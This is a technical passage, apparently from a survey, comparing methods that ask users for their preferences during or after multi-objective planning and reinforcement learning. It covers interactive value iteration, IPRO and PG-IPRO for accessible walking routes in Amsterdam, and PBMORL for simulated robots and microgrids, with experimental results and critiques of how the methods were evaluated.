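Those tests compared the interactive algorithm with a two-stage procedure that first computes all possibly optimal policies and only then asks. Both used simulated users with random utility functions, and $\delta$ was 0.05 in the following results, which are averages over 30 runs:

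| Rounds of choices | Policies | Asking during the search | Asking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,768 | 17.0 questions, 0.22 s | 8.9 questions, 1.69 s |
| 5 | 2.1 billion | 21.0 questions, 0.42 s | 10.9 questions, 14.46 s |
| 6 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 22.3 questions, 1.20 s | 12.2 questions, 2,103.53 s |
| 7 | 2 × 10³⁸ | 25.8 questions, 4.60 s | unfinished after 5 hours |
| 9 | 7 × 10¹⁵³ | 27.4 questions, 68.36 s | unfinished after 5 hours |

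Asking during the search greatly reduces computation but takes nearly twice as many questions. One reason is that its threshold is stricter. With six rounds, it must bring minimax regret below 0.0083 at every decision, while the two-stage procedure must bring it below 0.05 only once. The interactive algorithm also asks about decisions that the final policy may never reach.

The extra questions are worth the computing time they save only when the tree is large enough. With four rounds, the user answers eight more questions to save a second and a half of computing, which is too little to justify them. With six rounds, each additional question saves about three and a half minutes. From seven rounds on, the two-stage procedure gives no answer within five hours, so it is no longer a practical alternative. The calculation for policy learning treated extra questions as a minor burden, but for small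 planning problems they are the main one.

### Interactive value iteration

A decision tree has an end, but many tasks go on indefinitely. The standard method for a Markov decision process with known dynamics is value iteration, which starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each round, it calculates the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states for every action in a state. The highest result becomes that state's new value. It repeats this until the values hardly change.

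Picking the highest result requires numerical rewards, which users often can't provide. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier give the example of a doctor who will say that a patient is "in a critical condition" or "doing well" but won't give a precise number. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) therefore assume only that the user can rank the rewards.

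Suppose the rewards are bad, fair and good. The system replaces each with a vector, so that bad becomes (1, 0, 0), fair (0, 1, 0) and good (0, 0, 1). Value iteration then adds up these vectors, and the value of a policy is a vector of the expected discounted numbers of bad, fair and good rewards. The unknown numerical rewards are the weights on these counts. This turns a problem with one unknown reward function into a multi-objective problem with a linear utility function and one objective for each kind of reward.

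The scale is arbitrary, so bad can be worth 0 and good 1, which leaves only the value $x$ of a fair reward to find. The system can make many comparisons without asking the user. For example, two good rewards beat a good and a fair one whatever $x$ is. When the order of the rewards isn't enough, the system solves a linear program to check whether the user's earlier answers imply a preference. It asks a new question only if they don't, such as whether two fair rewards are better than one bad and one good. A yes means that $2x \geq 1$, which also implies that three fair rewards beat two bad and one good, so the system doesn't need to ask about that comparison.

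Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. But their algorithm asks more questions than it has to, because it asks one as soon as it finds two vectors it can't compare. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, give the example of a state with three actions. The system may be unable to tell which of the first two is better, but if the third beats both, the answer doesn't matter. They changed the algorithm to calculate the vectors for all the actions first, remove the ones it can already rule out, and ask only about the rest.

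They further changed the system to collect the open questions from all states and ask the most informative one first. To find it, the system can draw random reward functions that fit the answers so far and choose the question that divides them most evenly. They also let the algorithm tolerate small errors in the early rounds, when the values cover only a few steps ahead and close comparisons often don't affect the final policy. The tolerance shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm still converges.

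Gilbert and colleagues tested the changes on two simulated tasks. One assigns computing resources to servers as demand changes. The other chooses prompts for a person with dementia who is washing their hands, where too little help leaves the person stuck and too much is intrusive. The average numbers of questions over 20 runs were:

| Version | Servers | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
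| Questions delayed | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Delayed, most informative first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Delayed, ordered, small early errors allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Delay alone removed 42% of the questions in the first task and 32% in the second, and all the changes together removed 65% and 58%. Even so, few people would willingly answer 66 questions about bundles of rewards.

In a preliminary test, Gilbert and colleagues had the system wait for three rounds of value iteration before asking. On random problems with 50 states and ten kinds of reward, it then needed only about 25 questions. But without answers, the system has to carry several candidate vectors for each state from one round to the next, and their number can easily grow very large. Waiting until the last round would amount to front-first selection.

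### Computing the candidates first

*Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) presents a method that starts from a few policies and repeatedly improves them in different directions. It keeps a new value vector only if the vector lies outside the region that the existing ones span and is not too close to any of them. Once there are no more vectors to add, the system asks the user to make comparisons, choosing each one to split the remaining weight vectors roughly in half.

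They compared this method with the original interactive value iteration on random problems with 128 states and five actions, using 50 simulated users. At the finer of their two precision settings, the results were:

| Entries in the value vector | Questions per user, candidates first | Questions per user, interactive | Computing for 50 users, candidates first | Computing for 50 users, interactive |
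|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 100 s | 502 s |
| 3 | 16.0 | 42.2 | 14,567 s | 350 s |
| 4 | 15.7 | 67.8 | 4,795 s | 265 s |

The two methods had almost equal errors, though both errors were large with four entries. With two entries, computing the candidates first is better on both counts. It takes 57.5 seconds in advance and less than one second per user, while the interactive method takes ten seconds per user, so its total time is lower from the seventh user on.

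With three entries, computing the candidates first is slower than interactive value iteration, however many users there are. The preparation takes 52 minutes, and searching the roughly 154 candidates then takes 229 seconds per user, while interactive value iteration solves the whole problem in seven seconds. But computing the candidates first may be preferable if the user's time matters more than the computer's. Over the 50 users, it takes about 11 more seconds of computing for every question it avoids, which many people would accept. The advantage may be smaller against an improved interactive method. If Gilbert and colleagues' changes reduced the 42 questions by the same proportions as in their own tests, interactive value iteration would need only 15 to 18, about as many as computing the candidates first.

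The main obstacle to computing the candidate policies before asking the user is how many there can be. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) computed every policy that was best for some admissible reward function in random problems with 64 states. The average number of such policies rose from about 2 with two unknown quantities in the reward function to about 10 with four, about 760 with six and about 6,100 with eight. Computing the policies for eight unknowns took more than 22 hours per problem.

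In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), the same two researchers proposed a compromise. The system computes an approximate set of candidate policies in advance. Each answer makes some candidates unnecessary, and the system replaces them with new policies that are best for reward functions that are still possible. It stops asking when minimax regret falls below a threshold. In one test, 500 policies reduced the approximation's largest possible error to below 1% of its initial value. The amount of computation needed before the first question therefore depends on how much error the designer accepts at that stage, not on the size of the full set.

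### Computing only what the comparisons need

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses policies to measure the user's weights. It avoids both a large set of candidates and a question at every obstacle. The method requires a known Markov decision process, a linear utility function and a way of doing nothing that scores zero on every objective.

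For the running robot, doing nothing means standing still, with a return vector of (0, 0). The system computes the best policy for each objective alone, which gives the sprint and the walk, and asks a user whose weight on speed is 0.5 to choose between them. The walk is worth 5.5 to this user and the sprint is worth 5, so the user picks the walk.

The system now has to find out how much better the walk is. It asks the user to compare the sprint with a robot that walks on half its days and stands still on the others, which is worth 2.75. The user prefers the sprint. The system raises the share of walking days to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, at which point the user prefers the mixture, and then lowers it to 90.6%. The difference is now less than 0.02, and the user can't tell which is better. So the sprint must be worth about 0.906 times as much as the walk:

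$$1+8w\approx 0.906\,(9-7w)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w\approx 0.50$$

The system computes the best policy for this weight only at this point, and it finds the trot. It has solved three single-objective problems and asked six questions. It never computed the amble, and the user did not see the trot before receiving it.

With more objectives, the best policies for the separate objectives may not provide enough independent equations to determine the weights. The system then searches, without asking the user anything, for additional policies whose return vectors point in new directions. It chooses those with the longest vectors, because short ones would magnify the user's imprecision. For $k$ objectives, it solves at most on the order of $k^2$ single-objective problems, which means tens of problems for five objectives, compared with 10,626 for the full grid.

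If $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in value that the user can notice, the number of questions is at most proportional to $k\log(k/\epsilon)$. With a suitable setting, the loss of utility is at most proportional to $k^{13/6}\epsilon^{1/3}$. The cube root weakens the guarantee, because halving this bound would require the user to notice differences an eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

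The method also works well for many users. The choice of measuring policies depends on the user only in its first step, which finds the user's favourite among the $k$ single-objective policies. The system therefore needs at most $k$ sets of measuring policies for any number of users, and each new user adds some questions and one final policy to compute. A clearly wrong answer can still misdirect the search for the right mixture, but it doesn't cause the system to discard any policies. Once somebody notices the mistake, the system can repeat the questions and compute a new final policy.

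But a user can't judge a policy from a table of states and actions. A single run of each policy isn't enough either, because a policy that alternates between excellent and terrible runs could look better or worse than a mediocre one by chance. Shao and colleagues prove that for $k$ objectives, there is always a set of at most $k+1$ runs whose weighted average return exactly equals the policy's average return. A commuter could then compare a drive to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour. To find such runs without listing every one, the system extends a few partial runs one step at a time and reduces them to $k+1$ after each step. A random sample of runs would be easier to produce, but it could miss a rare crash, which may be the only thing a safety-minded user cares about.

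## Accessible walking routes in Amsterdam

A street map is another known environment. A planning program can calculate the exact length of any route and count the roads it crosses, so the only unknown is the user's preferences. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (Speziali, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) compares asking users for their preferences during the search with asking after it in this setting.

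Their work belongs to a project in which the City of Amsterdam is prototyping a route planner for people with limited mobility, such as wheelchair users. Navigation apps usually look for the shortest path, but Alisa Todorova of Maastricht University, who worked on the same problem with the city, points out that these users might prefer a longer path with fewer crossings, or accept only pavements of a certain width. To make the maps, the city measured obstacles and pavement widths in 3D scans of its streets and identified suitable crossings in satellite images (Accessible Routes in Amsterdam competition, 2025).

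For their test on real data, Speziali and colleagues chose one trip in the district of Osdorp-Midden and two objectives, the length of the route and the number of crossings. Lower is better for both. The front consists of seven routes:

| Length | Crossings | Best for users who would walk this much further to avoid one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 568 m | 8 | less than 6 m |
| 574 m | 7 | 6 to 12 m |
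| 586 m | 6 | 12 to 17 m |
| 603 m | 5 | 17 to 100 m |
| 703 m | 4 | 100 to 225 m |
| 928 m | 3 | 225 to 407 m |
| 1,335 m | 2 | more than 407 m |

The last column follows from the differences between neighbouring rows. Going from five crossings to four takes 100 extra metres, so a user who would walk up to 50 extra metres to avoid a crossing wants (603, 5), and one who would walk up to 150 wants (703, 4). Some users don't trade distance for crossings at a fixed rate. Someone who can manage at most three crossings will take the 928-metre route, no matter how short the routes with more crossings are.

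### Searching one rectangle at a time

Speziali and colleagues started from Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), a method for computing a Pareto front without user input. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues designed IPRO in *Divide and Conquer* (2024) to split a problem with several objectives into a series of searches, each returning a single solution. Each result rules out some of the remaining possibilities, and undiscovered solutions could still be among the rest.

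IPRO begins by optimising each objective alone. On the Osdorp trip this gives the 568-metre route with eight crossings and the 1,335-metre route with two. All other routes on the front must lie in the rectangle between them, which is called the bounding box. (With three or more objectives the worst corner of the box is harder to calculate, so IPRO uses an estimate.)

The next search needs a referent, a point that the new route has to beat on every objective. The worst corner of the box, at 1,335 metres and eight crossings, serves as the first one. IPRO passes it to a Pareto oracle, which can be any program that either returns an undominated route better than the referent or reports that none exists. If several routes qualify, the oracle can pick the one whose smallest improvement is largest. For a route with costs $v_j$, a referent $r_j$ and a best corner $b_j$, it maximises

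$$\min_j \frac{r_j - v_j}{r_j - b_j}.$$

The route (703, 4) achieves 82% of the possible saving in length and 67% of the possible saving in crossings, so it scores 67%, the lower of the two. The route (603, 5) scores only 50% because of its crossings, and (928, 3) scores 53% because of its length. The oracle therefore returns (703, 4). Röpke and colleagues also add a small multiple of the total improvement to each score to break ties in favour of undominated solutions.

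After finding this route, IPRO no longer has to search most of the box. Any route with at least 703 metres and at least four crossings is no better than this one, and no route can have both fewer metres and fewer crossings, because then (703, 4) would not be on the front. Two smaller rectangles remain, covering 39% of the original area. One runs from 568 to 703 metres with four to eight crossings, and the other from 703 to 1,335 metres with two to four crossings. Their best corners are (568, 4) and (703, 2), so no undiscovered route can beat (703, 4) by more than 135 metres or by more than two crossings. A guarantee of this kind is available after every search, so IPRO is useful even if somebody stops it early.

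With two objectives, IPRO searches the largest rectangle next. Its referent is (1,335, 4), and the oracle finds (928, 3). When the oracle finds nothing, IPRO closes the rectangle. Completing this front takes eleven oracle calls after the two initial searches. Five of them find the remaining routes and six confirm that the gaps between neighbours are empty. (A program that used the fact that crossings are whole numbers could skip those six, since neighbouring routes differ by only one crossing.)

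The number of calls depends heavily on the number of objectives. If $k_j$ is the range of objective $j$ divided by the error the designer will tolerate, rounded up, Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO needs at most

$$\prod_j k_j - \prod_j (k_j - 1)$$

calls. For a tolerance of a twentieth of each range, this comes to 39 calls with two objectives, 1,141 with three and 29,679 with four. An accessible route planner could easily have four objectives, for instance if it added pavement width and surface quality to length and crossings. IPRO would rarely need as many calls as this worst case allows, but a user waiting at the kerb can't wait for even a small fraction of them.

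### Letting the user choose the rectangle

The preference-guided version, PG-IPRO, uses the same rectangles but lets the user decide which one to search. The user sees a route and says which objective should improve, such as its length. The program picks a referent that guarantees an improvement on that objective and calls the oracle only for that region. It shows the new route next to the user's favourite so far. The user keeps one and may ask for another improvement.

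Suppose the user who would walk 50 extra metres to avoid a crossing starts at (703, 4) and asks for a shorter route. Only the rectangle from 568 to 703 metres can contain one, and it holds three. If the oracle applies the same scoring rule to this smaller rectangle, it returns (603, 5), which is the user's best route. The program has then computed four of the seven routes, including the two at the ends. The user who would walk 150 extra metres starts with the best route but can't know that. This user might ask for fewer crossings and reject (928, 3), then ask for a shorter route and reject (603, 5).

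When several referents qualify, PG-IPRO can choose the one closest to the current route, which produces small changes. It can also choose one near the midpoint between the current route and the best possible result on the chosen objective, which is the rule Speziali and colleagues used in their experiments. As printed, both rules add metres and crossings together, so the choice depends almost entirely on length unless the program rescales the objectives first.

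The oracle builds routes street by street. Before it starts, it calculates the shortest possible distance and the fewest possible crossings from every junction to the destination. It can then abandon a partial route as soon as even the best possible continuation would fall outside the chosen rectangle. It also abandons a partial route if it has already found a better one to the same junction.

When the user chooses a rectangle, the others stay on the list, unlike options pruned in the break-even calculation. A mistaken answer therefore wastes a round of interaction but doesn't eliminate the route. However, the published procedure ends the session as soon as the oracle finds nothing in the selected region. Under the closest-referent rule, a user at (928, 3) who asks for a shorter route can end up in the empty gap next to (703, 4), which ends the session even though several shorter routes exist.

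### Why the rival needs the whole front

Speziali and colleagues compared PG-IPRO with the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, which they call Gaussian process preference elicitation (GPPE). Diederik Roijers and Ann Nowé worked on both methods. GPPE uses the Gaussian process model of utility described earlier. In each query, the user compares their favourite route so far with a new one, and the model updates its utility estimates for all the routes.

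GPPE chooses the new route by its expected improvement. If $u^*$ is the utility of the best route so far, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\bigl(0,\; u(\mathbf{v}) - u^*\bigr)\right],$$

the average amount by which the new route would beat it, with a worse route counting as zero. Suppose $u^*$ is 0.5. A route with expected utility 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 0.004. A route with expected utility 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has one of about 0.076, because it has a much better chance of being excellent. GPPE would show the user the second route, although its expected utility is lower.

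GPPE computes the front before it asks the user anything, because it has to calculate the expected improvement of every route on the front to find the highest. The Gaussian process doesn't require this and could compare only the routes found so far. In *Multi-Objective Search*, a survey of route-finding with several objectives, Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2025) describe anytime algorithms that output some undominated routes quickly and keep adding more. A planner could start asking about the early routes while such an algorithm finds the rest. Salzman and colleagues call learning from the user's choices during the search underexplored, and Speziali and colleagues did not test asking questions while an anytime algorithm runs.

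### Who finds the good routes first

In the first experiment, Speziali and colleagues used 30 equally spaced points on a convex curve and another 30 on a concave one instead of a map. The oracle looked up the best point in the list. They simulated 300 users, who each answered up to 15 queries with a small amount of noise in their utilities, and measured the utility of the best solution shown so far, averaged over the users. On both curves, PG-IPRO led in the first queries, then GPPE caught up and the two stayed almost equal.

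How much this means depends on the users' utility functions, which the paper describes in two ways. In the experimental setup, each user's utility is a weighted sum of stacked sigmoids, with one stack per objective. A sigmoid is a smooth step, so a stack of them resembles a staircase, and utility can fall sharply when a route goes from five crossings to six. The conclusion instead describes the utility functions as linear. On a concave front, a user with linear utility always prefers one of the two end points, and PG-IPRO computes both before it asks the user anything, so the concave test would be nearly trivial for such users. The sigmoids are probably the correct description, since Zintgraf and colleagues also used them and Speziali and colleagues worked with Zintgraf's code.

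The second experiment used the Osdorp trip, with 50 simulated users and up to six queries each. PG-IPRO again often had the highest average in the first few queries, and GPPE typically needed a couple more to match it. But the trip has only seven routes, so GPPE was almost certain to catch up. The first comparison shows two routes and each later one can add another, so six comparisons are enough to show all seven. A program that picked new routes at random would also reach every user's best route by then.

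For a linear user, three well-chosen comparisons are enough on this front. The program can first ask about (603, 5) and (703, 4). If the user prefers (603, 5), it can then ask about (574, 7) and (586, 6), followed by (586, 6) and (603, 5). The user could also choose from a printed list of the seven routes. With so few routes, the trip is a weak test of how well either method works when there are too many to look through.

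Each round also requires more from a PG-IPRO user, who names an objective and then compares two routes, than from a GPPE user, who only compares routes. After two rounds, the PG-IPRO user has given four answers. If GPPE catches up with a couple more queries, its user has also given about four, so most of PG-IPRO's early lead disappears when counted in answers.

Naming an objective to improve may also be harder for a person than for a simulated user. Speziali and colleagues don't explain how their simulated users chose, but a program with access to the utility function can calculate which improvement would be worth most. A person who asks for fewer crossings doesn't know whether avoiding the next one will add 17 metres to the route or 225.

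Speziali and colleagues also put GPPE at a disadvantage by restricting it to pairwise comparisons. Zintgraf and colleagues had found in simulations that users reach higher utility in fewer queries when they insert each new option into a ranking. Two traffic experts from the city tested both forms on 75 possible settings for traffic control, with 11 objectives. They needed 22 and 20 pairwise comparisons to be satisfied, but only 8 and 12 ranking queries, and both preferred ranking.

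### Seventy seconds or five at a time

The project team interviewed people with limited mobility and found that they are not willing to interact with the system more than a couple of times and often just pick a satisfactory route. Speziali and colleagues therefore judge the methods mainly by how much they achieve in the first few interactions and how long the user has to wait. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Working with citizens to design an accessible route planner*, the designer Claudia Fonseca Pinhão says the team recruited participants through Cliëntenbelang, an organisation that represents people with disabilities, and had trouble finding new ones for each session. The finding may therefore rest on a fairly small group, but it fits ordinary experience with navigation apps.

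If users stop after two or three rounds, an early lead and a short wait matter more than whether the other method eventually catches up. Computing the full front for the Osdorp trip took 70 seconds, while computing one PG-IPRO route took 4.7 seconds on average. But the PG-IPRO user waits again in every round, so six rounds take about 28 seconds of computing, or 40% of the time for the full front, and 15 rounds take about as long as the full front.

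The user's own time reduces the advantage further. In a study by Zintgraf and colleagues, 50 online participants compared job offers and averaged 15 pairwise answers in a minute, or four seconds each. The traffic experts took about 8 and 11 seconds. Assume four seconds for a comparison and another four for naming an objective, and leave out the initial searches. Then $n$ queries take

$$70 + 4n \ \text{seconds with GPPE} \quad\text{and}\quad (4.7 + 8)\,n \ \text{seconds with PG-IPRO}.$$

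After two rounds, the total time is 25 seconds with PG-IPRO and 78 seconds with the other method. The totals are equal at about eight rounds, or between five and six rounds if each answer takes eight seconds. PG-IPRO is clearly faster for the impatient users in the interviews, but not for people who want to explore many routes.

Seventy seconds is also a surprisingly long time for a front of seven routes. Speziali and colleagues don't say which algorithm produced it. *Enhanced Multi-Objective A\* Using Balanced Binary Search Trees* (2022) reports tests on grid maps with three objectives, where all four methods took at most 0.1 seconds to solve the problems with few undominated routes. The *Targeted Multiobjective Dijkstra Algorithm* (2021) shows why two objectives are especially easy. If the program processes routes in order of length, each new route to a junction is at least as long as the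 earlier ones. It can only be useful if it has fewer crossings than the last route kept there, so the program needs just one comparison to check it. If a solver of this kind computed the Osdorp front in a fraction of a second, waiting time would no longer be a reason to ask for preferences during the search for this trip.

The advantage of interleaving would return on harder trips. Salzman and colleagues report that Pareto fronts on large road networks can contain thousands of routes. They add that most existing algorithms scale poorly beyond two or three objectives, and that approximate methods only partly solve this problem. Interleaving should help most on long trips across the city with four or five accessibility objectives, which neither experiment tested.

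A route planner also can't compute one front and reuse it for many users, as a robot manufacturer can. Every new pair of addresses has its own front, and most of those fronts would serve one person once. The user's preferences do carry over from one trip to the next. If the planner stores the fact that somebody would walk an extra 50 metres to avoid a crossing, it can add 50 metres to the length of a street for every crossing and run an ordinary shortest-path search without asking any questions. GPPE's model of the user could store such preferences. PG-IPRO stores only the routes and rectangles of the current trip, though Speziali and colleagues suggest adding prior assumptions about users' utility functions in future work. They also plan to test the method with real users.

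### When the oracle has to learn

The planner's oracle has a complete map, so any rectangle it reports as empty is empty. Röpke and colleagues originally built IPRO for reinforcement learning, where the oracle is a learning algorithm that has to train a policy for each referent. They used networks that take the referent as an extra input so that later calls can build on earlier training.

IPRO was tested on Deep Sea Treasure, a simulation in which a submarine must balance the value of the treasure it collects against the fuel it uses. Some of the best trade-offs lie in concave parts of the Pareto front, the set of all best trade-offs, where no weighted sum can find them. With two of the three learning algorithms, IPRO found the complete front in every run, while two methods based on weighted sums missed some solutions by wide margins. But IPRO needed more training data than Pareto Conditioned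 Networks, which learns many policies at once, because IPRO learns only one per iteration.

A learning oracle can also fail because training went badly. IPRO would then rule out a region that contains a good policy, just as pruning can discard sprinting before the robot has learned to run. Röpke and colleagues added a procedure to repair such errors. IPRO records every referent and result, and if a later search finds a policy in a region it had ruled out, it replays the record with the correction. The repair works only if a later search happens to find such a policy, and a user who steers the search and stops after three rounds leaves few later searches in which that could happen.

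## Simulated robots and microgrids trained around a user's comparisons

A simulated robot needs millions of training steps before it moves well, so a user who answers questions during training has to judge half-trained policies. In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Guo (2024) tested this interleaving of questions and training on seven robot tasks and a power network. They call the method both CBOB and PBMORL in the preprint, and PBMORL in the version published at ICML in 2026.

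Its most important front-first rival is PGMORL, which *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduced for robots of this kind. According to the survey *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), PGMORL maintains a population of policies and trains each on a weighted sum of the objectives, starting from evenly spread weight vectors. A prediction model then estimates which pairings of a policy with a weight vector would improve the front most, and PGMORL trains those next. It keeps the best policies found during training in an archive, and the user chooses from the archive at the end.

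PBMORL also trains a population in rounds. It differs mainly in using the user's answers, instead of a prediction about the front, to choose which pairings to train next.

### One round of PBMORL

Training begins with a seeding phase on evenly spread weight vectors, six for two objectives and 21 for three, as the grid formula gives for steps of 0.2. The learning algorithm is a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through small updates. Li and Guo include the seeding phase because asking the user questions at the start was ineffective, since the first policies were so poor that they misled the user.

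After seeding, each round starts by asking the user to compare two undominated policies. PBMORL can pick the pair at random, which is as good as any other rule before the first answer, when its model of the user's utility rates all policies alike. Alternatively, it scores each policy by how informative a question about it would be and shows the user the two highest-scoring policies. The answer updates the model, which is a Gaussian process of the same kind that GUTS uses.

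The model then gives every policy $\pi$ a preference score,

$$\psi(\pi) = \mu(\pi) + \beta\,\sigma(\pi),$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ is its expected utility, $\sigma(\pi)$ is the model's uncertainty about it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A policy can therefore rank highly because the user probably likes it or because the model knows little about it. In the earlier example, in which the user preferred the trot to the sprint, a $\beta$ of 1 gives the trot a score of about 1.4, the amble 1.3, the walk 1.0 and the sprint 0.4. The walk owes nearly all of its score to uncertainty.

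The scores determine who gets the next round of training. The top 80% of the policies keep their places and their weight vectors. To fill the other 20%, PBMORL creates a new, denser set of evenly spread weight vectors and moves each one part of the way towards the nearest weight vector of a top-ranked policy:

$$\ddot{w}_j = \tilde{w}_j + \eta\,(w^r_j - \tilde{w}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the evenly spread vector, $w^r$ is the favoured vector nearest to it, and $\eta$ is the fraction of the distance between them that $\tilde{w}$ moves. PBMORL draws some of the shifted vectors at random and pairs each with a random top-ranked policy. In an archive of ten policies, it continues training the eight best as before, drops the two worst, and starts a second line of training with new weights from two of the eight.

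Suppose that PBMORL has dropped the sprint and that the nearest favoured weight on speed is 0.5. With $\eta = 0.5$, an evenly spread vector with a weight of 0.9 on speed shifts to 0.7. The sprint is still the best gait at that weight, so a trotting policy trained with it may learn to sprint. PBMORL can therefore recover a trade-off that it dropped too early, though this depends on a lucky draw. Li and Guo added the shifted vectors after preliminary experiments in which training only at the favoured weights got stuck in local optima, policies that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

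The break-even calculation assumed a single cut after seeding, but PBMORL makes a small cut after every answer. A wrong answer therefore does less harm, but a slow learner must stay out of the bottom fifth in every round to avoid being cut.

### How close it came to the target

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In six of them there are two objectives. The cheetah, the swimmer, the walker and the humanoid trade forward speed against energy use, the hopper trades speed against jumping height, and the four-legged ant trades speed in one direction against speed in another. A seventh task gives the hopper all three objectives. (Li and Guo (2024), in *Supplementary Materials*, list the objectives alongside videos of the resulting policies.)

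In the last task, a controller sets electricity prices and distributes power among three microgrids, which are small local power networks. Two of them can store energy. The controller has to balance the benefit to the main grid, the benefit to the microgrids and the amount of stored energy.

Every method had 8 million simulation steps for each robot task and 4 million for the microgrid task. PBMORL spent 400,000 steps (5%) on seeding in each robot task and 40,000 (1%) in the microgrid task. It then asked 40 questions. If the questions were evenly spaced, a robot trained for 190,000 steps between questions. All results are averages over ten runs.

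The simulated user always cares about a single objective. Li and Guo set a target of 10,000 on that objective and report, in thousands, how far the best policy found is from it. In most tasks, no robot comes near the target, but subtracting the distance from 10,000 gives the policy's return. On the humanoid's speed, PBMORL's distance of 2.362 means a return of 7,638, while PGMORL's 3.796 means 6,204.

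The results for the tasks with two objectives follow. RA is an older front-first method that trains a separate policy for each weight vector. The last column compares PBMORL's return with that of whichever rival did better:

| Preferred objective | PBMORL | PGMORL | RA | Gain in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed along x | 7.709 | 8.383 | 7.795 | 4% |
| Ant, speed along y | 7.637 | 8.042 | 8.287 | 21% |
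| Cheetah, speed | 7.541 | 7.554 | 7.542 | under 0.1% |
| Cheetah, energy | 7.500 | 7.506 | 7.504 | 0.2% |
| Hopper, speed | 6.221 | 6.744 | 6.467 | 7% |
| Hopper, height | 4.587 | 6.160 | 4.903 | 6% |
| Humanoid, speed | 2.362 | 3.796 | 4.719 | 23% |
| Humanoid, energy | 4.099 | 4.393 | 4.451 | 5% |
| Swimmer, speed | 9.747 | 9.753 | 9.756 | 2% |
| Swimmer, energy | 9.850 | 9.850 | 9.852 | none |
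| Walker, speed | 8.048 | 8.189 | 8.297 | 8% |
| Walker, energy | 7.500 | 7.500 | 7.502 | none |

With three objectives, the hopper gained 4% on speed, 9% on height and nothing on energy. PBMORL was never worse than either rival, but it led by more than 10% in only two of the fifteen comparisons. Both involved difficult robots with many joints, where one would expect concentrated training to help most.

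Most of the ties are probably due to the tasks. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), which uses the same family of robot tasks, defines the energy reward as some constants minus the sum of the squared motor commands, so the reward is highest when a robot hardly uses its motors. The best policies for the cheetah, the walker and the three-objective hopper all have an energy return of 2,500, which is probably the maximum. A user who prefers these policies would be content with a robot that barely moves, which is easy enough for every method to find.

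Front-first selection can also do better than PGMORL. Even RA, which shares nothing between its runs, beat it in five of the fifteen comparisons, including both on the two-objective hopper. *PA2D-MORL* reports a score of 22.09 for the quality of its own front on that task, compared with 19.10 for PGMORL. That score covers the whole front, so it doesn't separately measure the policies at the ends. But on the hopper's height, PBMORL leads PGMORL by 41%, one of its largest leads over that method, and leads RA by only 6%.

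In the microgrid task, Li and Guo compared PBMORL with MOIA, an evolutionary algorithm designed for that problem. PBMORL's distances for the three objectives were 1.149, 0.000 and 0.030, and MOIA's were 1.845, 1.001 and 0.061. They report that PBMORL's policies completely dominated MOIA's. Since MOIA's policies were worse on every objective, they were not close to the front, so this result probably reflects PBMORL's learning algorithm more than its questions to the user.

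### What the distances leave out

Li and Guo also report the average distance of all the policies a method returns, and PBMORL leads by much more on this measure. For the cheetah's speed, the best policies from PBMORL and PGMORL are almost equally good (7.541 and 7.554), but the methods' averages are 7.542 and 8.584.

This average penalises any method for covering the front. Suppose a user of the running robot cares only about speed and the target speed is 10. The sprint is 1 away from the target, the trot 4, the amble 6 and the walk 8. A method that returns only the sprint has an average distance of 1, while a method that returns all four gaits has an average of 4.75, even though the user can pick the same sprint from both sets. The average measures how many unsuitable policies the user has to look through, but it doesn't measure the quality of the one they end up with.

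The equal budgets also favour PBMORL, because each of its runs serves one kind of user. PBMORL needs three runs, or 24 million steps, to serve the three users of the three-objective hopper, while PGMORL produces one front for all of them in 8 million steps. A fairer test for several users would give PGMORL the same total number of steps, or let PBMORL's runs share a seeding phase. For one user, the comparison shows what interleaving can achieve with a fixed amount of training, but not how much training it saves, because Li and Guo don't report when PBMORL first matched PGMORL's final result.

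### Answers that made training worse

Li and Guo repeated the experiment with two other models of the user, while still asking one question per round. One variant used a ranking support vector machine, which learns to put policies in order but gives no estimate of its own uncertainty. The other used an earlier preference-learning method that estimates the user's weights. Converted to returns, some of the results were:

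| Preferred objective | Gaussian process | Ranking model | Weight model | PGMORL, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed along x | 2,291 | 1,667 | 2,254 | 1,617 |
| Hopper, speed | 3,779 | 434 | 579 | 3,256 |
| Hopper, height | 5,413 | 1,649 | 78 | 3,840 |
| Humanoid, speed | 7,638 | 3,676 | 764 | 6,204 |

On the hopper and the humanoid's speed, both alternatives did far worse than a method that asked nothing during training. The simulated user's preference was fixed and simple, so the poor results came from how the variants used the answers. This is the preprint's most useful result for deciding when to ask. With a poor preference model, asking after training may lead the user to the wrong policy while the right one still exists, but asking during training can prevent the right one from ever being trained.

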